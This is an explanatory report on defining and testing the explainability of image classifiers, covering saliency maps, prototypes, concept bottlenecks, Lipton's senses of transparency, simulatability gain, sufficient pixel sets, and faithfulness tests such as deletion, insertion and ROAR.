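# Explainability of image classifiers: how to define it, how to test it, and whether it costs accuracy

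## What an image classifier does and what explaining it can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the program's answer. Such programs can identify handwritten digits on cheques or the species of a bird in a photograph. Nearly all of them today are neural networks, which compute the scores through long chains of multiplications and additions, using numbers learned from labelled pictures rather than rules written by people. A network can be very accurate even though nobody, including its builders, can state how it separates one class from another. Explainability research tries to work out how it does this, and much of the difficulty is that researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation.

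### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a colour picture as an array with three dimensions (height, width and colour channel), in which each entry of an ordinary 8-bit picture lies between 0 and 255. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a photograph of a daisy on a lawn consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Pixels in the daisy's white petals have high red, green and blue values, while those in its yellow centre have high red and green values and low blue values.

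A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit in the first layer has a small grid of weights called a filter. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. Suppose, for simplicity, that the picture has one colour channel and that a 3 × 3 filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Where dark grass (value 40) meets a white petal (value 240) to its right, the sum is 3 × (240 − 40) = 600. In the middle of the petal, where all nine values are 240, the sum is 0. So this unit responds to places where the picture brightens from left to right. The network slides the filter over the whole picture to produce a map of such edges. Most networks then set negative sums to zero, so the petal's right edge, where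 the sum is −600, does not appear in this unit's map.

The second layer repeats the procedure on the maps from the first, and its units can respond to combinations of edges, such as a curve. Pooling steps between layers shrink the maps (by keeping, say, only the largest value in each block of four), so units in later layers cover more of the picture. One of them may respond to a ring of petals, and another to a pattern that has no name. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum. Suppose the photograph scores 9 for "daisy", 7 for "bee" and 4 for "rapeseed", with every other class far behind. A standard formula, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives about 88%, 12% and less than 1%, so the classifier labels the photograph "daisy".

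Training sets the weights by starting from random values, running labelled pictures through the network and repeatedly shifting every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition had 60 million parameters. Anyone who has the file can inspect all of them, but a person can learn nothing usable from the list about how daisies differ from bees.

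### The benchmarks and the score for guessing

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of pictures. MNIST, the easiest, contains grey 28 × 28 pixel pictures of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Good networks get well over 99% of the test pictures right. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) contains photographs of 200 bird species, many of which differ only in details of bill or plumage. The competition version of ImageNet, fixed in 2012, has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training pictures and 50 validation pictures per class, as Russakovsky and colleagues report. Its classes include 120 breeds of dog but very few flowers, one of which is "daisy".

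The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. The ImageNet competition mainly used a more lenient measure, top-5, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five highest scores. Russakovsky and colleagues justify this by noting that annotators gave each picture a single label. A photograph of a strawberry next to an apple may be labelled only "strawberry", and nothing in the picture shows which of the two the annotators chose. Wrong labels are a rarer problem, and a check of 1,500 test pictures by the same researchers found 5.

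An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% on MNIST, 0.5% on CUB and 0.1% on ImageNet. A top-1 accuracy of 30% is three times the accuracy of guessing on MNIST and 300 times on ImageNet.

Claims about explanation often concern a single class, and for these, accuracy on an ordinary test set is misleading. ImageNet's validation set has 50 daisies among 50,000 pictures, so a program that always answers "not a daisy" is right 99.9% of the time. A balanced test set avoids this problem by using equal numbers of pictures from inside and outside the class, such as the 50 daisies and 50 other pictures. On that set, the same program scores 50%, which is also the average score for random guessing.

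The tester still has to choose how many pictures to use and which ones stand for "everything else". With 100 pictures, the score from flipping a coin has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a result of 56% would be weak evidence of doing better than chance. The choice of the 50 "everything else" pictures also affects the score. A crude rule such as "some white next to some yellow" might do quite well if they show container ships and dogs, but would probably do much worse if they show rapeseed and white butterflies on flowers.

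Even a fair accuracy score does not show why a network's answers are right. If most daisies in the training images grow on lawns, the network could score well by detecting lawns. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual metrics are calculated only from predictions and correct labels, so people who ask for an explanation as well as a good score must want something the score does not capture.

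### What researchers offer as explanations

Suppose the network has answered "daisy" and someone asks why. Researchers have offered at least six quite different things in reply.

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each pixel counted towards the answer, according to some method. The simplest method computes how much the daisy score would change for a tiny change in each pixel, and paints the influential pixels bright. Ideally, the petals are bright and the grass is dark. Lipton warns that such a map applies only to the picture at hand, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, measures influence at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser heat map of regions. *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) adds that a person who does not already know which parts of a picture matter can hardly judge whether the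 heat map is valid.

A simpler kind of explanation uses example pictures. For the daisy, a program can retrieve the training pictures that produce the most similar responses inside the network, which shows a viewer what the network treats as alike. For a single unit, it can retrieve the pictures that produce the strongest response.

Feature visualisation generates an artificial image, instead of using existing pictures, to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. The program adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the response. If the unit responds to petals, petal-like shapes should spread over the image. In an early attempt from 2015 that Lipton describes, dog faces appeared all over the image, probably because the training set contained so many animals.

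Some classifiers have a concept bottleneck, a layer that scores named concepts, and predict the class from those scores alone. For the daisy, the scores might be 0.9 for white petals, 0.8 for yellow disc and 0.1 for wings. Bennetot and colleagues build a similar classifier, in which one network translates the picture into the entries of a knowledge base and a logistic regression (essentially a weighted sum of those entries) picks the class.

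A prototype is a stored part of a training photograph, such as the tip of a petal. The classifier compares regions of the new picture with its prototypes and adds up the similarities, so a viewer can see which region resembled which prototype and how much each match contributed to the label "daisy".

The most ambitious kind of explanation is mechanistic. It describes what the network's internal parts compute and how they combine to give the output. For example, some units might detect pale curved edges and another a yellow disc, while a later unit responds when the disc lies inside a ring of edges and raises the daisy score. An experimenter can check such an explanation by interfering with the particular units it describes.

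Some classifiers are interpretable by design: before training starts, their computation is restricted to a form that people are meant to be able to follow. Concept bottlenecks and prototypes are examples of such restrictions. A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of a network that was not built to be followed. Saliency maps and feature visualisations are the standard examples.

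The six also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) separates local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, which concerns the patterns a system follows in general. A heat map is local. It may show why the network classified one picture as a daisy without showing how the network recognises daisies in general, including whether it tends to rely on the lawn around them.

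### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton contrasts post-hoc explanation with transparency, by which he means some understanding of how the model works. He divides transparency into three separate ideas.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. In the strict version, a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The 2012 network fails this test, since just reading out its 60 million parameters at one per second would take almost two years. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition leave room to disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a large model may need little work for each prediction. A decision tree may have an enormous number of branches while any one prediction follows a single short path, so a person may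 be able to simulate the tree for one picture even if it is far too large to read in full. He concludes that no family of models is interpretable in itself, since a long enough list of rules is less transparent than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) applies this idea to neurons, layers and blocks of layers. Work on images usually uses it in this way, to ask whether a unit responds to something one can name. Lipton warns about parts that only look meaningful. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. A unit labeled "petal" may deserve similar suspicion, because its effect on the daisy score depends on the rest of the network.

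Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model converges on a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. This kind of transparency does little to explain the daisy classification, because someone could understand training completely and still not know how the finished network responds to petals.

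Later papers distinguish the three senses differently. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define algorithmic transparency as a person's understanding of the procedure by which the model produces its *output*. Their example is a program that finds the most similar stored case and copies its class. Bennetot and colleagues use the term in the same way. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) orders the senses so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't guarantee this, because a person could follow every step of a small network whose training nobody can analyse. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) refers to a mathematical process from input to output that is fully open to scrutiny. Taken literally, that would include any network whose weights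 are public, which is surely not what most people mean by transparency.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask what evidence would support a claim that a model is transparent. They sort this evidence by how close it comes to actual use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing a real task. For example, botanists could check a classifier's labels on survey photographs, with only half of the botanists given explanations. If that half catches more of the errors, the explanations help with that job. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask for a comparison with explanations that people have written for the same purpose. Such studies are slow and need experts, but they measure performance on the task the system is meant for.

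Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. The experimenter may show two explanations and ask which is better. This is cheap, but it measures which explanation people prefer, and they may well prefer a false one. In forward simulation, participants see a picture and an explanation and must predict the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the network labels the daisy a bee, participants should answer "bee". In counterfactual simulation, they must say what would have to change in the picture for the network to produce a different output.

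Functionally grounded evaluation replaces human subjects with a formula, such as the number of concepts a classifier uses, with fewer counting as better. Researchers can compute it quickly for many models. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this kind of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formula tracks something people can use. They doubt that such formulas compare well across different kinds of models. Counting alone cannot show whether a classifier with five concepts is easier to follow than one with five prototypes.

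They also argue that many systems need no explanation, either because errors have no serious consequences or because the problem is so well studied that people trust the results. One of their examples is sorting post by postal code, which is very close to classifying the digits in MNIST. Explaining a digit classifier is therefore mostly a way to practise and test explanation methods, and success on digits does not show that a method works where people need explanations.

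### Words and questions

Researchers don't agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human, which makes the two words nearly equivalent. *NEWRON* (2021), following an earlier survey, treats interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one that includes anything done to show the model's inner workings. Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls it ill-defined ten years later.

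In this report, "explainable" describes any classifier that someone claims to have a usable account of, whatever the source of that account. "Interpretable" appears mainly in the phrase "interpretable by design". Tests measure an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the network computes, and its simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanation can predict the network's outputs on new pictures. This sense of simulatability is looser than Lipton's, because a person may predict well without carrying out any of the network's multiplications. An explanation can allow good predictions without being faithful. If every daisy in the test pictures grows on a lawn, people told that a network recognizes daisies by their petals may predict nearly all of its answers, even if it actually relies on the lawn.

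Four questions remain. How should we define explainability so that a classifier could lack it? How do we test for it? When do we fully understand a network? Does making a network understandable make it less accurate, as Bennetot and colleagues assume when they write of a trade-off between performance and transparency?

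## Writing a definition of explainability that can fail a test

The claim "this classifier is explainable" can't be tested until someone says what would count against it. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wanted "concrete, falsifiable notions of interpretability". They called a model locally interpretable only if people could work out its output for a given input and also its output after a small change to that input. They chose the items so that guessing would score 50%, and compared the answers of 930 people with that figure. Very small neural networks passed on the original inputs, with 60% of answers correct, but failed on the changed ones, with 54%, so they did not meet the definition.

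### Six choices to make before the test

Doing the same for "this network's daisy answers are explainable" means making six choices, preferably in writing and before anyone sees a result.

The first is whether the explanation covers one prediction, one class or the whole network. Even a hundred good explanations of individual photographs of daisies may have too little in common for anyone to predict the network's answer to the next photograph from them.

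The definition should also name the audience, because different people need different explanations. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Engineers looking for the fault need details of every subsystem involved, while the driver only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can step in. Test participants should resemble the intended audience. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, recruited students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations relied on ideas like conditional probability. A good result with such students would be weak evidence that the same explanations work for botanists.

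The claim may concern faithfulness, human use or both. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how an explanation can resemble a human one without being faithful. If the correct label is A and the model answers B, an explanation that supports A will score well on similarity to human explanations because it resembles what a person would write, but it will misdescribe the model. Similarly, if the network labels a daisy "bee", a paragraph about white petals may read well but be wrong about why the network chose that label. Testing human use requires people's predictions of the model's output, while testing faithfulness requires changing the picture or the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

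The choice of test pictures can determine the result. If a network classifies 95% of them correctly, a person who ignores the explanation and names the flower will predict 95% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal prevent this by balancing the items the model got right against those it got wrong. The set should also contain unusual pictures, such as daisies on gravel and lawns without daisies. Whoever writes the explanation must not have seen the test pictures.

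The test also needs to compare how well people predict the model with and without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's study, users correctly predicted 63% of a model's classifications of film reviews and 71% of its classifications of income records before seeing any explanation. If they had scored 75% afterwards, little of that score would have been due to the explanations, even though it would have looked respectable.

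Finally, the definition needs a pass mark. "Significantly better than guessing" is a weak one. With nearly a thousand participants, the 60% above is overwhelming evidence against pure guessing, yet people were still wrong two times in five. A better pass mark would depend on how the explanation will be used. For example, a botanist who relies on an explanation to decide which labels to check by hand can say how many wrong predictions she could tolerate.

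### Prediction gain

Researchers have proposed several definitions that already come with a number. For simulatability, the number is usually a difference between two accuracies:

gain = accuracy at predicting the network from picture and explanation − accuracy from the picture alone

If people correctly predict 55% of the outputs from the pictures alone and 70% with explanations, the gain is 15 percentage points. A program can make the predictions instead of people. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains a second model, with the same architecture as the first, to predict the first model's outputs.

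A positive gain shows that the explanation contains information about the network's outputs that this particular predictor can use. The gain measures how much the explanation helps, not how well people understand the network. If people already predict 97% of a simple network's answers without an explanation, an explanation can add at most 3 percentage points.

An explanation can get a high gain by giving the answer away. "The network found a daisy" lets anybody predict "daisy" but explains nothing. Hase and colleagues, who work with text models, correct for this by having the predictor also guess from the explanation alone. They put the items where this guess succeeds in a "leaking" group and the rest in a "nonleaking" group, then average the two groups' mean gains with equal weight. Suppose 160 of 200 items leak, with a mean gain of 40 points, and the other 40 have a mean gain of 5. The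 raw gain is 33 points and the adjusted gain is 22.5. They don't treat leaking as a fault in itself, since by their estimate human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one text collection and 97% in another. The correction is crude for a yes-or-no question like "daisy or not?", because random guessing alone would put about half the items in the leaking group.

Hase and Bansal avoid the problem in their forward test. Users study explanations of one set of examples, then predict the model's outputs for different examples without explanations that could reveal those outputs. This seems the better design for testing a claim about a whole class.

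### Sufficient pixel sets

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation without reference to people at all. Building on work by Chockler and Halpern, they start with a picture *x* and the network's label for it, *N(x)*. Take a set *S* of pixels, keep their original values, and replace every other pixel with a fixed masking value, such as black. Call the result *x_S*. The set *S* is an explanation if

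1. *N(x_S)* = *N(x)*, so the masked picture still gets the same label, and
2. no smaller set contained in *S* has this property.

A set is "minimal" here if none of its pixels is superfluous, even if another set is smaller. Imagine a network that outputs "daisy" when the petals and disc are both visible, and also when only the lawn is visible. The petals and disc form one explanation and the lawn forms another. Someone who sees only the first will miss the network's worst flaw, which is that it can output "daisy" from the lawn alone. Images often have several explanations in practice, and Chockler and colleagues extract four separate ones from a single photograph of a starfish.

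They prove that even checking whether a given set is minimal is computationally intractable in general, so finding exact sets is infeasible for real pictures, and their tool, ReX, approximates them. It cuts the picture at random into four rectangles, tests which combinations preserve the label, cuts the important rectangles up again, and repeats the process from 20 random starts to rank all the pixels. It then uncovers pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label again. On ImageNet pictures, these sets cover on average 3.3% of the picture for ResNet50 (a standard convolutional network), 2.9% for ConvNeXt (a newer one) and 16.9% for a vision transformer, which processes the picture as a sequence of patches.

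Such a set shows only that, with this masking value, these pixels are enough for the network to give this picture this label. Chockler and colleagues point out that if the network gives a completely masked picture the same label, the explanation is the empty set. A more serious problem is that a set can satisfy the definition without helping anyone understand the classification. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, use a stricter condition, under which the network must give the label a probability above a threshold such as 90%. For one ImageNet network, they needed about 9% of the pixels on average, many of them along the picture's border. For a pizza, the set traced the plate and the table. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, they kept 5% of each picture's pixels. Networks classified these remnants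 about as well as whole pictures, while four human participants got 19.2% right, against 10% for guessing.

Carter and colleagues think the network really does rely on the plate and the table, mainly because new networks trained only on such remnants do almost as well as networks trained on full pictures. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) reports a result that suggests otherwise. For four random ImageNet pictures and five random labels, including "shovel" and "gibbon", there was always a sparse set of pixels that made a vision transformer give the wrong label with over 90% confidence. If a picture of anything contains a sufficient set for "shovel", then finding a sufficient set for "daisy" in a daisy photograph hardly proves that the network used it. The retraining evidence doesn't quite settle the matter, because the first network's answer determines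 which pixels survive, and their pattern may itself reveal the label. Sufficiency should therefore count as evidence about what *could* produce the answer, but a further test is needed to show what did.

Requiring the pixels to look sensible would not help. Chockler and colleagues treat overlap between an explanation and a human-drawn outline of the object as a sign of quality. But if the network uses the table, a faithful explanation has to include the table, which lowers its score on this measure.

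### Size limits and named units

A definition can also limit the number of steps a person must follow. Slack and colleagues count the arithmetic and logical operations that a model performs on a given input. In their example, the same decision tree needs 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, because the second takes a longer path. People made more mistakes with trees as the count rose. Logistic regression and neural networks showed no clear trend, though participants struggled with the largest networks, which needed roughly 100 operations.

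No ordinary image network can meet that standard. A single 3 × 3 filter needs 9 multiplications and 8 additions at each position, and a 224 × 224 picture has about 50,000 positions, so one filter in the first layer takes some 850,000 operations. Researchers who want a size limit for image classifiers therefore count something later in the network, such as the number of features that contribute to each class, with five as one proposed limit. Such a limit ensures that the last step is short, but a network can meet it with five features that nobody can name, each of which depends on millions of weights in earlier layers. A size limit is useful only with a test of whether people can tell what each feature responds to.

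One such test measures how closely a unit's response matches a named concept. People outline the concept, say petals, in a set of pictures, and the experimenter marks the region where the unit responds above some threshold. A common score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the petals cover 2,000 pixels and the unit responds on 1,500, of which 1,000 are petal, the score is 1,000 / 2,500 = 40%. A high score shows that the unit's response coincides with the concept on those pictures. But the experimenter can only find concepts that are on the list. A unit for "pale edge against green" may get the name "petal" because nothing closer is listed. The score also doesn't depend on what later layers do with the unit, so a unit that matches petals perfectly could have no effect on the classifier's score for daisy.

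### Chance-corrected recovery

Reporting the share of a network's accuracy that an explanation accounts for makes bad explanations look better than they are. This share is the accuracy of a simpler system built from the explanation (for instance, a rule that combines a petal unit and a disc unit) divided by the network's accuracy. If the network scores 95% on a balanced daisy set, random guessing scores 50% and so "recovers" 50 / 95 = 53% of the network's accuracy.

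Chance-corrected recovery removes the part that guessing would give anyway:

recovery = (explained score − guessing) / (network score − guessing)

The coin now gets 0% and the network itself gets 100%. The correction matters more when there are fewer classes. Suppose a network scores 90% and the explained system scores 60%, a raw ratio of 67%. On a balanced yes-or-no test for one class, where chance is 50%, recovery is 10 / 40 = 25%. On the ten digits of MNIST, where chance is 10%, it is 50 / 80 = 63%, and on all 1,000 ImageNet classes it is still 67%. An explanation with a raw ratio of 67% may therefore capture most of what a network does or rather little of it.

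"Guessing" has to mean the best score available without looking at the picture. On ImageNet's ordinary validation set, always answering "not a daisy" scores 99.9%. The network can get at most 50 more pictures right than that, which is too few to measure recovery well, so this test also needs a balanced set.

A serious limitation of recovery is that it compares scores, not answers. Two systems that each score 80% on a yes-or-no question can disagree on up to 40% of the pictures if they make their mistakes in different places. A lawn detector could therefore recover most of a petal detector's score. It is safer to also measure agreement, the share of pictures on which the explained system, or a person using the explanation, gives the same answer as the network. The same correction for guessing applies, with 100% in place of the network's score. When guessing gives 50%, an agreement of 90% becomes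 (90 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 80%.

### How many pictures a pass mark needs

A measured score is an estimate, and it is less precise when it comes from fewer pictures. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent pictures, the usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 pictures and 90% agreement, the margin is about 4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 86% and 94%. Correcting for chance doubles the margin in this case, because it divides by 50 points instead of 100, so the 80% above has a margin of about 8 points.

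So a rule like "passes if it scores 90% on 200 pictures" is unreliable when an explanation's true rate is close to 90%. An explanation with a true rate of 87% would pass about one time in eight. The tester can instead require the lower end of the confidence interval to be at least 90%, and use more pictures if that proves too demanding. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pictures, so an interval of 2 points either way requires about 800.

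When people make the predictions, the formula often gives too narrow a margin of error. The 63% that Hase and Bansal report for film reviews is based on 1,144 responses, for which the formula gives a margin of less than 3 points either way. They estimate 7 points, presumably because a few dozen students gave all the responses and some students predict better than others. Their intervals for the gain from a single explanation method, with roughly 180 to 320 responses per method, extend 8 to 13 points either way. A study of that size would usually miss a true gain of 5 points.

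Someone who tries ten drafts of an explanation on the same 200 pictures will also probably find one that scores well by chance. Slack and colleagues considered 28 statistical tests and tightened the threshold for each to account for that number. A simpler precaution is to leave the final test pictures unused until only one draft remains.

### A full specification for "daisy"

Here is what a complete claim could look like for one ImageNet class. The numbers in the example results are invented.

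| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| What is explained | When one particular network, with its weights frozen, answers "daisy" |
| The explanation | One page with examples: the network answers "daisy" if it finds white petals around a yellow disc, whatever the background |
| Audience | Adults with no training in machine learning |
| Kind of claim | Human use and faithfulness, with a separate test for each |
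| Pictures | 200 new photographs for prediction and 200 edited ones for faithfulness |
| Comparison | People who answer the same questions without the page |
| Pass mark, human use | Lower end of the 95% interval above 80% correct, and above 10 points of gain |
| Pass mark, faithfulness | Lower end of the 95% interval above 80% correct |

The 200 new photographs come in four groups of 50: daisies that the network labels "daisy", daisies that it labels as something else, other things that it labels "daisy", and other things that it doesn't. A participant who always answers "yes" scores 50%. A participant who identifies every flower correctly but doesn't know how the network works also scores 50%, because the network is wrong about half the pictures. Finding enough errors will mean searching through odd photographs, such as daisies on gravel or white butterflies on yellow flowers, so the test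 will include unusual cases. ImageNet's 50 validation daisies are too few for this, and its training daisies are unsuitable because the network has already been fitted to them. The mix is deliberately harder than everyday pictures, so the result doesn't estimate how well people would do on those.

Each participant judges only one photograph, to keep the answers independent. Two hundred people have the page and 200 don't. Paying each person $3.50, as Slack and colleagues did, would cost $1,400. If 180 people with the page and 116 without it predict correctly, the rates are 90% (86 to 94) and 58%. The gain is 32 points, give or take 8, so the page passes. If only 168 people with the page were correct, it would fail, because the interval around 84% extends down to 79%.

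For faithfulness, an editor takes 100 photographs that the network labels "daisy" and replaces the lawn with gravel, and takes 100 more and paints the yellow disc green. If the page is right, the label should survive the gravel and disappear with the green disc. Suppose it survives in 95 cases out of 100 but disappears in only 62. That makes 157 correct out of 200, or 78.5%, and the page fails. People can use it to predict the network, because photographs with daisy petals nearly always show the disc as well, but it overstates what the disc contributes. (Some of the changes could also come from the editing itself, a difficulty for any test that alters or removes pixels.)

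### The objection that explainability is many things

Beaudouin and colleagues would object to any general pass mark. They write that explainability "means many things in many contexts" and can't be separated from the harm or concern it is supposed to address. Credit applicants, crash investigators and radiologists want different things from an explanation, so a single definition will suit at most one of them.

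This seems right, and it counts against a universal certificate of explainability, but not against testing. Beaudouin and colleagues recommend first settling the audience, the setting, the possible harm and the legal requirements, then looking at the available tools, and then choosing what to explain and in how much detail, given the costs. Someone who has done this has made most of the choices that a test needs. For the car, there could be two tests, and a system could pass one and fail the other. One would measure whether drivers who get the warning intervene in time more often than drivers who don't, and the other whether engineers with the detailed logs find a planted fault sooner than engineers without them.

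If each use has its own test, developers can pick an easy one. A written specification makes that choice visible but doesn't prevent it. Slack and colleagues' interpretation of their own tasks is a sensible safeguard. They treat being able to do the tasks as necessary for understanding the model, but not sufficient.

Some uses of explanations are harder to score. A person who wants to contest an official decision needs reasons she can dispute, and predicting the classifier's next hundred outputs is of little use to her. One could still test explanations for this use by giving them to half of a group of applicants and checking whether that half challenges more of the wrong decisions without challenging more of the right ones.

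## Testing whether an explanation matches what the network computes

In the daisy test, an editor changed the lawn and the disc by hand because the written explanation mentioned them. A saliency map ranks every pixel in the picture, so researchers let a program do the editing. It alters the pixels that the map ranks highest and records what happens to the network's output. (For mechanistic explanations, experimenters intervene on internal units instead, as in a procedure called causal scrubbing.)

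### Deleting and inserting pixels

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores, deletion and insertion, which have become standard. Unlike overlap with a hand-drawn outline, neither counts it against a map if it marks background that the network really uses. To compute the deletion score, a program

1. records the network's probability for its chosen class on the original picture,
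2. sets the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 1%, to a constant value such as black,
3. records the probability again, and repeats until no pixels are left, and
4. plots the probability against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell sharply as soon as the program removed the top-ranked pixels. For insertion, the program starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the map's order, so a large area is good.

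Here are invented curves for the daisy photograph, with a random order of pixels for comparison. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, so the area under each curve is its average height.

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map's order | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
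| Insertion, map's order | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The random order is needed because some networks' probability collapses whichever pixels are removed first. On such a network, even a random order could get a deletion score of 0.18. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), maps made by covering one region at a time scored worse on insertion than a random baseline in three of four comparisons.

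Petsiuk and colleagues used the two scores to argue for their own method for making maps, also called RISE. It applies thousands of random masks to the picture, one at a time, runs each masked version through the network and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. In 2018, on ImageNet pictures and a ResNet50 network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

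These numbers depend heavily on how the program alters the pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if it restores an oval region on a plain background, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They used a blurred background for insertion partly for this reason, and report that it raises every method's score. For deletion they still set pixels to a constant value, because a good network can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. Studies also differ in how many pixels they change. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most change all of them, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. If the deletion test above stopped at 20%, the average heights would be 0.59 and 0.79 instead of 0.18 and 0.37. So it isn't surprising that RISE's insertion score on ImageNet was 0.73 in the original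 paper but only 0.50 in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). Scores from different papers are not comparable unless these choices match.

Even within one study, insertion and deletion scores can rank methods differently. In that survey, RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, far ahead of ε-LRP and DeepLift (both 0.28), which pass the class score backwards through the layers. But on deletion, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.044 and the other two scored 0.014. One explanation, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they restore more of the secondary evidence early on.

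Both *Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance!* prefer deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one. The argument is reasonable, but both papers also propose methods that do worse than RISE on insertion, so preferring deletion favors their own methods. An independent tester should compute both scores. If the scores rank two maps differently, neither map has been shown to be more faithful.

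### Removing pixels and retraining

An image of a daisy with 40% of its pixels blacked out is unlike any image in the training set. If the network no longer classifies it as a daisy, the blacked-out pixels may have contained the evidence it relied on, or the network may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar kind of image.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

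Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a saliency map for every training and test picture, replaces the 10% of pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The score is the new network's accuracy on the altered test pictures, averaged over five training runs. The tester then repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. A map is considered better if accuracy falls faster as more pixels are replaced. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues ran the test with pixels chosen at random and with pixels chosen by an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

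The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 input numbers, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and deliberately ranked the useless inputs first. Removing inputs in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

Several popular methods did badly on photographs. Hooker and colleagues tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative values while computing the gradient). On all three photo collections, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest did less damage than removing random ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the picture.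 SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

ROAR requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repetitions each, which required 120 training runs. It used CIFAR-10's small images because ImageNet would have taken too long.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one the tester wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose a network recognises daisies purely by the lawn, and a faithful map marks the lawn. A network retrained without the lawns learns to use the petals, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can hide a drop in accuracy, and suggest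 looking for a sudden fall at higher removal levels. Such a fall could show that the pictures contain two cues, but not which one the original network used.

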